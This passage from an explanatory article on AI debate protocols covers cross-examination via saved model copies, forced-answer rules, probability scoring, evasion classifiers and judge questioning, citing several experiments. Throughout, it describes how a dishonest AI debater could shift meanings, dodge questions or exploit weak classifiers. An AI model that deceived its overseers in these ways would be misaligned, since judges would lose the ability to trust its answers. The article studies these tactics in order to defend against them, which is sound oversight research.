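For the 2019 rule, the copy needs everything the debater had seen when it made the statement and nothing that came later. The designer cuts the transcript at that point, adds the question and samples several answers. The answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the designer turns the randomness off, the copy will give the same answer to the same question each time, which amounts to a commitment.

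Some models reason privately before they write. If a debater decided in its private reasoning what "the iceberg" would mean, a copy restored without that reasoning has to guess, and the copies of a truthful debater may guess differently. The designer should therefore save the reasoning along with the statement. The designer should also save any notes or files that the debater can change and restore them to their earlier state, or the debater could use them to tell its copy what has happened since.

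The wording of the question can also let the copy guess which step is in dispute, for example if the honest debater asks what "the iceberg" means *in view of the spilling water*. The honest debater wants to avoid this and can write a neutral question, but if it fails to, automatic checks on the saved context would not catch the mistake.

### Why the rule might settle much larger questions

Irving and colleagues showed that narrowing can settle problems in PSPACE, provided the debaters can tell the judge what the computation's memory contains at each disputed point. Barnes and colleagues claim that with cross-examination, debate can settle problems in NEXP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that may be exponentially long, so each extra character in the question can double the proof's length. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is widely believed to be larger.

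Saved copies help, for example, when the doubling computation uses much longer numbers. The computer starts with the first thousand digits of pi, doubles the number at each of 1,024 steps and keeps the last thousand digits. The dishonest debater gives a false first digit for the final number. When the honest debater asks for the number at step 512, the dishonest debater cannot fit it into 250 characters and gives a vague description instead.

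In the first round, the vagueness does little harm. Only one number at step 512 follows from the start, and it differs in at least one digit from any number that would lead to the false result. The honest debater can ask about a suitable digit and then choose which half to dispute. A round or two later, both ends of the disputed stretch are themselves vague. An enormous number of readings of the midpoint may then fit the first half, and an enormous number may fit the second. The honest debater cannot rule them all out with a manageable number of questions.

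Saved copies get around this because the honest debater can question a copy of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate. Suppose that, for every digit at every step, these copies give the same answer more than half the time. Their usual answers then form a table of about a million digits that nobody has to write out. The honest debater argues as though the dishonest debater had committed to the whole table. If the table begins with the right number and ends with a wrong digit, it must break the doubling rule somewhere, and the honest debater narrows the debate to that place.

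The judge can check a digit in the table against just two digits from the previous step. When a number is doubled, each new digit depends only on the old digit in the same place and on whether the old digit to its right is at least 5. Suppose the table has a 3 followed by a 7 at step 600, and a 6 in the place of the 3 at step 601. Doubling the 3 gives 6, and doubling the 7 carries 1, so the new digit should be 7, not 6.

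The dishonest debater might expect this and claim in the last round that the new digit was 7 all along. But copies from the start of the debate usually answer 6. Each copy is more likely than not to contradict the new claim, so the chance that none of ten copies does is less than one in a thousand.

The computation in this example can be worked out from its starting point, but NEXP also includes problems in which somebody has to find the proof. Suppose a short formula specifies which points are linked in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points. One debater claims that every point can be given one of three colours so that no two linked points match. The colouring is too large to write down, but the opponent can ask one copy of the debater for the colour of a point and another copy for the colour of a point linked to it. If the claim is false and the copies answer from a fixed colouring, the opponent can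 ask about two linked points whose colours match. If the copies make up colours as they go, those that receive the same question will disagree.

### What the larger result assumes

The copies must be independent. If one copy could see which colour another had given, it could pick a different colour for the linked point and hide the clash. Similarly, a copy that could see which half of the computation was in dispute could choose digits that hide the inconsistency.

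The honest debater also has to know what the copies will say. It can ask about any digit, but asking about all million would defeat the purpose, and a table of colours for 2¹⁰⁰ points would be impossible to check. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, because they are copies of each other. The honest debater can then predict the copies' usual answer to any question, or how often they will give each answer if they are inconsistent.

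A reader of their account objected that copies don't automatically know each other's plans. For example, two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the internal values that a model computes as it runs. This would give the honest debater access to the dishonest debater's thinking but wouldn't guarantee that the honest debater could use it.

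Like the PSPACE result, the NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. The saved copy of the dishonest debater may reveal any digit on request, but this doesn't help if the honest debater doesn't know which digit to ask for.

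The practical benefit of saved copies doesn't depend on the NEXP result. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can get the answer it needs by asking one question about one phrase. The stronger assumptions matter when the argument has so many ambiguous parts that the honest debater has to predict most of the answers.

### Other rules with the same name

Researchers now use "cross-examination" for several rules, and a proof about one of them need not apply to another.

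*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines cross-examination in a way close to Barnes and colleagues' rule. Both debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other says where it claims there is a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The paper proves that this works for any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, and the number of queries to an oracle, which represents human judgment, stays fixed. The honest debater works only slightly longer than the computation takes. Polynomial-time problems are a smaller class than NEXP, but the proof doesn't require debaters with unlimited power.

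Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" to mean that one debater performs a computation and the other accepts it or points to an error. They apply this to the judge's own work: after the debate, one debater writes out every intermediate result the judge would have calculated to reach a verdict, and the judge checks a single disputed result. This saves the judge a great deal of work, but it doesn't involve questioning a saved copy of a debater that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. The debates they study can still decide roughly the problems in PSPACE.

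*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a version for computations that involve chance. One debater claims that a program will output 1 with a probability of at least two-thirds, and in each round states the probability of the next bit in the program's working. The other debater, the cross-examiner, either accepts that probability, and the bit is drawn at random, or stops the debate by disputing it. The cross-examiner disputes only these probabilities and doesn't ask what the first debater meant. If it stops the debate, the judge checks only the disputed probability, and if it never does, the first debater wins.

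An auditor who reads that a system uses cross-examination should therefore check whether the questioned debater can see how the debate has gone since its statement. If so, the debater can still choose whichever meaning is convenient.

### Substitutes when the debaters are people

Barnes and colleagues wanted to test the rule with human debaters, who can't be copied. They proposed two substitutes.

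The first is backtracking, in which the debate returns to an earlier round when a debater answers a question about that round in a way the opponent didn't expect. The debater confirms the answer, and the two debaters replay the debate from there, with the opponent free to make different choices. If the dishonest debater says in round four that "the iceberg" in round one meant only the ice, the honest debater can go back to round one and dispute the step that this meaning makes false.

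Once the debaters get through a whole debate without backtracking, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, so the result is the same as if both had committed to their answers from the start. But this could take exponentially long, and a debater who is about to lose could keep asking to go back. The debaters therefore have to act in good faith and tell each other in advance what they mean. Barnes and colleagues consider this acceptable because the people are only standing in for AI systems, which would use real saved copies. The arrangement can test whether the rule would work if debaters followed it, but not how they would try to abuse it.

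The second substitute uses teams of two and requires less good faith. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate. The debaters can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, and both of them can read the notes, but the judge can't. If the honest debater suspects that the opponent has changed an answer to suit the moment, the honest debater can issue a challenge:

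1. The opponent's partner returns, reads the debate and notes up to the statement in question, and answers the same question.
2. The honest debater's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers without being told who wrote which.
3. If this partner correctly identifies the answer from the person who saw only the earlier part, the honest team wins.

An opponent who distorts an answer to fit later events should answer differently from their partner. Clear notes should help two truthful partners give similar answers.

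Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, and readers quickly found problems. A partner who guesses blindly is right half the time. A dishonest team with a 20% chance of winning should therefore challenge at once, because a blind guess raises its chance to 50%. Making the challenger lose after a wrong guess doesn't remove this incentive. One reader said a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning. The rules also didn't cover the case where the two answers are identical.

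The same reader suggested asking the debater and the partner a yes-or-no question and awarding the win to the challenger if their answers differ. This removes the blind guess, but the challenger could then ask something so obscure that two honest people answer differently. Another reader objected that a dishonest pair could always answer yes. The proposer replied that the challenger can word the question so that a yes supports the challenger's argument. The objector also pointed out that yes-or-no questions catch less trickery. Suppose a player in a word-guessing game hasn't picked a word and gives answers that rule out as few words as possible. The player and the partner can both say yes when asked whether there is a word, but they are likely to be caught if asked to name it.

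In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement comes in and answers the cross-examination questions. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, and the debaters have a reason to leave clear notes. The teammate still doesn't know what the debater was thinking, so an honest team can contradict itself over something missing from the notes. A saved copy of an AI system should have this problem less often.

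### A game that may have no stable strategy

Debate training is meant to push an AI system towards the best strategy, which the designers hope is honesty. Barnes and colleagues suspect that cross-examination creates a game with no equilibrium, which means that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side could do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps the same one.

A dishonest debater under cross-examination does better if its saved copies give the same answers it does. It also does better if its opponent can't predict those answers, since an opponent that can predict them can pick the right step to dispute. The answers therefore have to be predictable to the saved copies but not to the opponent, which is also a copy of the same system.

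Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Teammates must play the same move or their team loses, and the other team can see any method they use to coordinate.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each player should choose at random. But two teammates who choose separately at random will match only a third of the time, so a team that always plays rock would win seven games out of nine against them on average and lose only one. Yet a team that always plays rock loses every game to one that always plays paper, which loses every game to one that always plays scissors. No matter how a team mixes its moves, the other team can find a strategy that beats it.

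A system trained on such a game might cycle through strategies without settling on one. Barnes and colleagues say that the incentives are "obviously weird" and could produce strange or unstable behaviour in training, but they don't show that this happens.

Unlike the rock-paper-scissors game, debate might have a strategy that is safe to reveal. If an honest debater wins at least half the time against any opponent, it doesn't need to be unpredictable, and two honest debaters would be in equilibrium. The concern is more serious where honesty doesn't have that advantage, for example early in training, when neither debater can reliably find the other's mistakes. Training may then reward a debater for switching between dishonest meanings faster than its opponent learns to predict them.

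Barnes and colleagues also mention that cross-examination may give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse a debate until it ends in a draw, but they don't describe a specific method. A dishonest debater could try to overwhelm an honest opponent by quoting many answers that need further explanation, although each quotation would use up one of its own arguments.

### The evidence that it works

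Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they didn't publish judges' accuracy with and without it. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that changes to the rules had probably fixed the problem of ambiguity, and that she was most pleased with the cross-examination rule. These impressions come from people who designed the rule and tried it with human substitutes, so they are better evidence that the rule can be used than that it beats a determined dishonest debater.

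A limited search found no experiment comparing language-model debates with and without saved copies under otherwise identical rules. The recent work it found was theoretical. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, describes the finer points of debate rules as less explored. It remains unknown how much saved copies improve a judge's accuracy or how often they trip up truthful models.

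## Writing a rule that forces an answer

When a saved copy refuses to answer a question, the judge has to decide whether the refusal was reasonable. A forced-answer rule leaves less of that decision to the judge by fixing in advance which answers a debater may give, what the debater loses by giving none of them, and who decides whether a reply counts as an answer.

### The permitted answers

Suppose the honest debater asks whether floating ice displaces its own weight of water. If the only permitted answers are yes and no, the dishonest debater can't change the subject or ask a question back. A program can check that the dishonest debater has complied, and if that debater is a language model, the program can block every other output. Answering "yes" undermines the argument about the bubble, while "no" is a false claim that the honest debater can make the next topic.

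Debaters need more options than yes and no when a question is ambiguous. Whether "the iceberg" displaces more water after its air escapes depends on what "the iceberg" means, so either answer could commit a truthful debater to something false. The ambiguity also gives a dishonest debater an excuse to take back its answer later.

Debaters in long arguments often don't know the answer to a question, and allowing "don't know" as an answer helps them. But it also lets a dishonest debater avoid any question, because the judge can't see what the debater knows. Asking for a probability is stricter. A debater with no idea can say 50%, and the designer can score the answers so that a debater who does know loses points by saying 50%.

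The remaining option is "the question is faulty, because...". Debaters in the free-text debates of 2019 used complaints like this to avoid answering, so a rule that permits them should require the debater to finish the sentence with a claim the opponent can dispute. A debater who says "the iceberg" has two meanings should state both and answer the question for each. A debater who says the question assumes something false should name the assumption.

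| Permitted answers | How a dishonest debater can still evade | What the judge has to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | Say later that the question was ambiguous | Whether the answer is true |
| Yes, no, don't know | Pretend not to know | Whether the ignorance is believable |
| A probability | Stay near 50% on questions that nobody will score | How likely the claim is |
| "The question is faulty, because..." | Invent a fault | Whether the fault is real |

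Requiring debaters to either give a probability or name a fault in the question seems the best default, because a truthful debater can then answer almost any question accurately, but it also requires the most from the judge.

Somebody else can deal with some complaints about wording. In their experiments with people, Barnes and Christiano let the debaters ask a "question-definer" what the original physics problem meant. This person could read other problems from the same set but not the debate or the answer, and was supposed to know about as much physics as the judge. If a debater asked the unclear question, a saved copy of that debater can explain it, so a request like "What do you mean by the density varying?" doesn't have to use up a turn.

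### Games that keep a record of commitments

Philosophers wrote rules that force an answer decades before AI debate, mostly to study fallacies. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* connects such rules to Socrates' conversations and the cross-examination of witnesses, where sharp questions more or less force a speaker to commit.

The best-known game comes from C. L. Hamblin's 1970 book *Fallacies*. *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues* (Woods and Walton, 1978) sets out its rules. Two players, White and Black, take turns, and each has a commitment store, a list of the statements that player currently accepts. When White makes a statement, it goes on White's list, and it also goes on Black's list unless Black's next move denies it, declines to commit to it or asks why.

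Hamblin stressed that a commitment is not a belief. This makes the record easy to use with AI debaters, because holding a model to its earlier statements doesn't require finding out what it believes.

If White asks "Why S?", Black has four options:

- deny S;
- say "no commitment S", which removes S from Black's list;
- offer a statement that is equivalent to S by definition;
- give a reason, in the form of a statement T together with the claim that T implies S.

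Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, describes a duty to prove a challenged claim at the next move or give it up. He also quotes a rule from Walton and Krabbe's 1995 dialogue system requiring a challenged player to present at least one argument at the next move.

Walton's summary of Hamblin's rule lets Black respond to "Why S?" by asserting S again, where the 1978 version provides for a denial. A debate designer shouldn't copy Walton's wording, because a debater could then meet every challenge by repeating itself. Letting a debater respond with an equivalent statement has nearly the same weakness. But if debaters had to defend every claim, a dishonest one could waste its opponent's space by challenging claims nobody doubts. Walton mentions that some philosophers exempt claims like "There have been black dogs" for this reason.

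Walton's example of an argument about a garden rake shows another gap. Alfred accuses Bob of stealing the rake and says Mary saw him take it. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred ignores this and asks Dana to prove that Bob did *not* steal the rake. Hamblin's basic rules allow this because Dana made a statement rather than asking a question. Alfred's silence adds "Mary has lied in the past" to his list of commitments, but he has still moved the argument away from his witness. A forced-answer rule for AI debate has the same gap if it covers only questions. The 2019 narrowing rules closed it by making debaters concede or challenge every objection.

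Hamblin's players can also withdraw commitments, and Woods and Walton show that this can lead to circular arguments. White asks why A is true, Black cites B, and White accepts A. White then withdraws B and asks why B is true, and Black cites A. Every move is legal, even under two extra rules that Hamblin discussed, one of them meant to block circles. Mackenzie's *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979) examines circular argument in games that allow withdrawal.

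A judge reading one short round at a time could easily miss such a circle. A program could record which claims support which and reject any answer that leads back to its starting point. Alternatively, the designer could ban withdrawal, as in the Obligation Game, which Hamblin also formalised, but an honest debater would then be unable to retract its mistakes.

Hamblin didn't require a player's commitments to be consistent, since that would mean the player had to notice even very remote consequences of what it had accepted. Instead, he gave the opponent a move called "Resolve". If Black's commitments include both a statement and its denial, White can demand that Black drop one of them. This move is useful in an AI debate because the opponent finds the contradiction and the judge only has to look at two sentences.

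### Questions that assume something false

In the ice-cube puzzle, the water level stays the same. Suppose the dishonest debater asks, "Does the level fall because the ice shrinks or because the air escapes?" An opponent who picks either answer concedes that the level falls.

In Hamblin's game, the questioner must make the assumption visible by writing out the possible answers as full statements, here "the level falls because the ice shrinks" and "the level falls because the air escapes". The question assumes that at least one is true. The rules permit four kinds of reply.

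| Reply | Is the answerer committed to the assumption? |
|---|---|
| "Neither statement is true" | No, and the denial goes on the answerer's list |
| "I'm not committed to either of them being true" | No |
| "The level falls because the ice shrinks" | Yes |
| "I'm not committed to the ice explanation, and I'm not committed to the air explanation" | Yes |

In the last "don't know" reply, the debater declines to say which explanation is right but still accepts that the level falls. If a rule permits "don't know" without distinguishing this reply from one that accepts nothing, a loaded question can trap a debater who is trying to be careful.

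The questioner also takes a risk, because under Hamblin's rules asking the question puts its assumption on the questioner's own list. The honest debater can reply that neither statement is true and ask why the level should fall at all. The dishonest debater must then defend or withdraw the assumption it tried to hide in the question.

A debater can avoid accepting a loaded question's assumption by denying it or by declining to commit to it. A denial gives the opponent a new claim to attack, whereas declining commits the debater to nothing. A designer worried about evasion should therefore require any debater who rejects a question as loaded to deny the assumption or give a probability for it.

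Barnes and Christiano's later rules avoid part of the problem, because the judge can prefer "France has no king" to "yes" or "no" without deciding whether the original question had a true answer.

### What a debater loses by not answering

The simplest penalty for not answering is to lose the debate. This is easy to enforce when the permitted answers are yes and no, but dangerous when somebody has to decide whether a long reply answered the question, because one wrong decision overrides everything else in the debate.

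Barnes and colleagues proposed a lighter penalty for evasive answers under cross-examination. A debater who won't say whether it accepts a claim can't rely on that claim later. A debater who was holding the claim in reserve therefore loses the part of its case that depended on it, but the penalty doesn't hurt a debater who rejects a badly worded claim and has no use for it.

But this works only for claims that the evasive debater needs. In the ice-cube debate, only the honest debater wanted to argue that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so forbidding the dishonest debater to use that claim has no effect.

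For such claims, the designer needs a default like Hamblin's, under which the opponent may treat the claim as accepted. The honest debater can then build on the point about weight without using any characters to establish it. With both penalties in place, a debater that won't answer can neither use the claim nor object when its opponent does. The default is the harsher penalty and gives a dishonest questioner more to exploit, because a false claim could be treated as agreed when a truthful debater legitimately objects to the question's wording. It should therefore apply only after the debater has had the chance to name a fault in the question.

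Both penalties also require someone to recognise the claim when the debater rewords it. A debater who refused to say whether the ice gets lower in the water might later argue that "less of it shows above the surface". Hamblin left open how far a commitment should extend to its immediate consequences, and suggested that different games could set different limits. In a debate, the opponent can point to the earlier refusal and let the judge compare the two wordings.

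### Scoring a probability

Under win-or-lose judging, a debater that says 99.99% usually beats one that correctly says 98%. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its best average score when it states the probability it believes.

The logarithmic rule sets a debater's score to the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the answer that turned out to be true. The score is zero if that probability was 1 and negative if it was lower.

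| Answer | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average if the claim has a 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Honesty gives the highest average score in general. If the true chance is *q* and the stated chance is *p*, the average score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope as *p* changes is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The average falls as *p* moves away from *q* in either direction.

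The last row of the table shows that pretending not to know lowers a debater's score. A debater who knows that a claim is 98% likely but says 50% scores about 0.6 points less on average than by saying 98%. Saying 50% is still the best answer for a debater who really has no idea, so the judge doesn't have to work out who is pretending.

Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration or barely penalize it. If the debater earns the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the honest 98% averages 0.961 and the exaggerated 99.99% averages 0.980, so exaggerating scores higher. Squared error is a proper rule, but the average errors are 0.0196 for 98% and 0.0200 for 99.99%, which is probably too small a difference to influence training much. The logarithm separates them clearly, but it gives an infinitely bad score to a debater who says 100% and is wrong, so the designer has to cap the permitted answers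 at something like 99.99%.

The debaters must also maximise their expected score rather than their chance of outscoring the opponent. If the designer awards the win to whoever has more points, the overconfident debater again wins 98% of the time.

The judge still has to decide whether the claim was true, and the rule can require them to be very confident. If one debater says 99.9% and the other 96%, the logarithmic rule favours the higher answer only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem when they laid out parts of honest arguments about physics. The largest disagreement at the points left for the judge was roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

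### Answers that depend on earlier answers

Separate probabilities can misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose a letter is in one of two drawers and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater argues that the letter is missing by claiming that the left drawer is empty and that the right drawer is empty. The honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance. A judge who multiplies these probabilities gets a 25% chance that both drawers are empty, although the honest debater is certain that one of them isn't.

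Barnes and Christiano solve this by having both debaters answer each question assuming that the questioner's answers to its own earlier questions were right. The honest debater gives the left drawer a 50% chance of being empty. The next question becomes whether the right drawer is empty *given that the left one is*, and the honest debater answers 0%. The chance that both are empty is therefore zero, which is correct.

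This also stops a dishonest debater from presenting real uncertainty about each step as uncertainty about the conclusion. It doesn't help the honest debater choose which step to question, which is the harder problem in an argument with thousands of steps.

The rule makes the record harder to read, because by the twentieth question an answer may depend on nineteen assumptions, some of them false. If the questioner has already claimed something plainly wrong, later answers describe a situation that doesn't exist, so the honest debater should dispute that claim before going further.

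### Judges who forget the question

When a rule allows free-text answers, someone has to notice when a reply doesn't answer the question. People are surprisingly bad at this. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports experiments with mock political debates in which listeners rated a speaker who fluently answered a similar question above one who haltingly answered the actual question.

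In each experiment, the second speaker gave the same answer about universal health care, whether the moderator had asked about health care or illegal drugs. Listeners then tried to pick the moderator's question from four options, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

In the first experiment, 88% of listeners given no special instructions remembered the question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged it. Many believed the moderator had asked about health care. Of the listeners told to think about whether they liked the speaker, 25% remembered the question, compared with 69% of those told to watch for whether the speakers answered their questions. Cruder dodges worked less well. In another experiment, 70% of listeners remembered the question when the moderator asked about the War on Terror and got the answer about health care.

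In the last experiment, Rogers and Norton kept the text of the question on the screen during the answer. This raised correct recall after a dodge from 39% to 88%, almost the same as when the speaker answered the question he was asked.

A debate interface can copy this with almost no extra effort from the judge by printing the question directly above every reply. It can also prompt the judge to say whether the reply answered the question before saying who is winning. A judge who thinks only about which debater is more convincing is much like the listeners who thought about whether they liked the speaker.

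How often judges catch dodges can matter more than how severely they punish them. A debater might win 10% of the time by answering and 60% of the time by dodging unnoticed, but lose automatically if the judge catches the dodge. If judges caught 39% of dodges, dodging would still win about 37% of debates. If they caught 88%, it would win about 7%, and answering would be the better choice.

These rates probably don't carry over directly. Rogers and Norton measured whether listeners remembered the question, and anyone who remembers that it was about illegal drugs can tell that an answer about health care didn't address it. In physics, an evasive answer is harder to spot. A judge can read "How much water does the ice displace?" above a reply about how high the ice floats and still not realise that the reply doesn't answer the question.

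### Using a language model to detect non-answers

The designer could use a classifier to detect evasive answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a competition to do this for interviews with US presidents. Systems had to label each answer as a clear reply, an ambivalent reply or a clear non-reply, and then choose among nine finer categories, such as dodging, deflection and partial answer.

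The organisers scored the systems by macro-F1. For each category, this combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and the results are averaged over the categories. A perfect system scores 1. The best system reached 0.89 on the three levels of clarity but only 0.68 on the nine categories, which was no better than the organisers' own baseline. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper by one of the leading teams, reports a median of 0.72 on the three levels. The winning team first identified the type of evasion, then rechecked its less confident labels and worked out the level of clarity from the type.

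Human annotators also disagreed. Thomas and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.71 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the second distinction as its system's main difficulty. The scoring was also lenient, since a label counted as correct if it matched any annotator's.

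These error rates are too high for an automatic penalty. On 308 development examples, about 19% of the replies that the CSE-UOI system finally labelled clear non-replies were something else. A rule that made a debater lose whenever the system applied that label would be wrong in nearly a fifth of those cases. The system also missed evasions, as 28% of the replies it labelled clear were not clear.

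The competition's categories also don't match what a debate needs. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists claiming ignorance and asking for clarification as clear non-replies, but either can be a proper answer in a debate. Each makes up only about 3% of the data, according to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), so a classifier has few examples from which to learn the difference between real and pretended confusion.

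Presidents, moreover, did not practise against these classifiers. If a classifier's output affects the reward, training will favour the dodges it misses. It is safer to have the classifier flag a reply and let the judge, who can see the question, decide whether to apply the penalty. Answers of yes, no or a probability need no classifier. The designer needs one mainly to check the reason given after "the question is faulty, because", where detecting a false excuse can require as much knowledge of the subject as answering the question.

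## Choosing who asks the questions

A rule that forces an answer is only as useful as the question. If nobody asks how much water the floating ice displaces, the dishonest debater never has to commit to a figure. The rules described so far mostly let the opposing debater ask the questions, but the judge or a separate model with no side in the debate could also ask them.

### Questions from the opponent

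The opponent is usually the best-informed questioner, because it is a copy of the debater it is questioning. It also has a strong reason to ask the most damaging question, because only one of them can win. Its questions add little work for the judge, who reads only the answers the opponent quotes.

However, an opponent can only ask about errors it has found, and counter-questions like those in the iceberg debate can distract it from them. The dishonest debater can also ask questions to trip up a truthful opponent.

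### Questions from the judge

The debaters can only guess where the judge is confused, but the judge knows. A judge who doesn't know what "displaces" means can save both sides several hundred characters by asking one question.

But a judge who doesn't know the answer also doesn't know which point will settle it. In the ice-cube puzzle, a judge who has just read about the escaping air will probably ask where the air goes. The dishonest debater can answer truthfully and at length, which keeps the debate on the air. A judge who thought to ask about the weight of the displaced water would already be close to solving the puzzle.

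*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reports an early experiment with human debaters in which judges could ask questions. Nineteen people, most of them experienced in competitive debating, acted as debaters and judges. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which only the debaters could read. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. The judge also had 750 characters per turn to ask questions, explain how they understood the debate or tell a debater what they still had to prove.

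The comparison was consultancy, in which a single adviser, called a consultant, argues unopposed for one of the two answers. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. They could ask questions in both formats, so the ten-point gap measures the effect of having an opponent. The measurement is imperfect because the team developed the consultancies only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time.

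Asking questions didn't make up for the missing opponent, and it took longer. Consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average and debates 2.7.

Michael and colleagues then examined the wrong verdicts, about 25 under each method. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The consultant could hide a passage without refusing a question if the judge didn't know the passage existed. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right evidence, but Michael and colleagues expected this to become harder with larger bodies of evidence and more skilful consultants.

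The honest debater was often at fault in the debates the judge got wrong, failing to use important evidence in 46% of them and failing to respond to the other debater in 21%, or about five debates. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. The analysis shows that the right to question an opponent helps little when a debater doesn't use it, but it doesn't show how often dodging a question succeeded, because it has no category for dishonest debaters who dodged.

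Judges also stopped too soon. A quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after one round, and another 8% ended as soon as the judge had changed sides. In both cases, the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the verdict. The scoring may have encouraged this. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each round they added. A judge who gave the correct answer 95% would have had to reach about 98% to offset the penalty for one more round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the first one and after any change of mind, which would be easy to add to any debate with a human judge.

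The debaters could see the judge's stated probability throughout. This helps an honest debater find what still needs explaining, but it also shows a dishonest debater which argument is working. Letting the judge ask questions creates the same problem, since every question reveals something about what the judge believes.

### Did the questions help, or the opponent?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had AI debaters argue before human judges who already held opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, acted as the debaters and the consultant. Each session had three rounds, and judges could question whoever was arguing.

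Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Among the sceptics, the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

The consultancy results also show that questioning a lone consultant does little to protect a judge when the consultant is wrong. Judges finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended that answer, and in about 37% when it defended a wrong one. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time after questioning a consultant that argued against it.

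Judges could ask questions under both methods, as in the 2023 experiment, so the ten-point difference between the methods again measures the effect of having an opponent. By contrast, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges could question the consultant but not the debaters. In the debate sessions, they read a finished debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and nuclear fusion.

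Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

| Study | Could judges question the debaters? | Could judges question the consultant? | Final accuracy, debate | Final accuracy, consultancy |
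|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Yes | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The bottom row compares judges who read a debate without asking questions to judges who questioned a single speaker with no opponent. The nine-point gap understates the opponent's contribution if questions help judges, and overstates it if questions mislead them. The two groups also started from different levels, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Still, the debate readers improved without asking anything, so debate can work without questions from judges.

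None of the three studies compares debates that differ only in whether the judge can ask questions, which is the comparison a designer needs. In a preliminary test in 2026, judge questions made no significant difference.

The case for letting an AI judge ask questions is weaker still. Carro and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the same subjects. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it questioned a consultant, and from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read debates, although the second drop might be chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. This would explain why model judges gained from debates in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

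On this evidence, a judge's questions are best limited to asking what a word means and insisting that a debater answer something the opponent has already asked. Neither requires the judge to guess where the error is. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest letting judges announce that debaters must respond to every claim.

### Questions from a separate model

A separate examiner has no answer to defend, and it can work through a transcript without tiring. In an early version, *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023), one language model questions another about a factual claim and checks the replies for contradictions.

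Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, built a more structured examiner. It starts with a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and the model's explanation of that answer, and then works in four steps:

1. It breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. It looks for statements that would make good questions. Its first choice is a chain that leads from one of the answer options, through a fact in the question, to a claim in the explanation.
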